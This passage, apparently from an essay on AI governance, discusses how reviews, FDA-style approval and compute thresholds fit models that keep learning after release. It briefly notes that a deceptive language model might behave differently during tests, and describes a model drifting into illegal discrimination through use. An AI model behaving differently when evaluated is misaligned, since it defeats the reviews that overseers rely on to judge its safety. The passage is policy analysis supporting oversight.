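OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe. The reviews are designed for a distinct model that moves from one stage to the next. Composer doesn't fit that pattern because each checkpoint learns from the previous one's users, which makes research and release parts of the same cycle. OpenAI could apply its rule to snapshots of a learning system, or review the learning procedure and its limits instead of a particular model.

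The FDA does something close to reviewing the procedure, but its approach depends on devices having a narrow purpose. The manufacturer of the intensive care software can measure success with two numbers and check them against what happened to real patients. A general-purpose assistant may write code and discuss a divorce on the same day, and no small set of numbers can measure success at both. Medical devices also gain unplanned abilities rarely enough that requiring a new application each time is reasonable. In general-purpose models such abilities are common, and they are often the reason for letting the model learn. Finally, there is no reason to expect an ordinary scan-reading program to behave differently during tests, but a deceptive language model might.

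Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, argues that continual learning could also make regulation harder. Some laws, including the EU's AI Act, use the computing power spent on training to decide which models need closer regulation. Training compute would be a less reliable guide if models gained abilities in use. If every user's model changed separately, there would be at least as many models to regulate as there are users.

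Responsibility would also be harder to assign. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that trains a model not to discriminate, a software company that adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent whose daily use gradually teaches it to discriminate illegally. The agent caused the change without intending it, but knows far less than the developer about how to prevent it. Continuous monitoring of each copy might reveal the problem, but it would reduce users' privacy. Regulators might instead control how developers allow their models to change.

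Pre-approval could work for particular kinds of learning. A developer might get approval for a coding assistant to learn a company's naming conventions, with a fixed minimum refusal rate for dangerous requests and a list of tools it may never give itself. Reviewers could test that plan much as they would the FDA's examples. They couldn't test a plan that way if it let the assistant learn whatever made its users more satisfied, because the plan wouldn't specify what might change. The developer would have to keep that kind of learning in-house until evaluators had tested a snapshot of the model.
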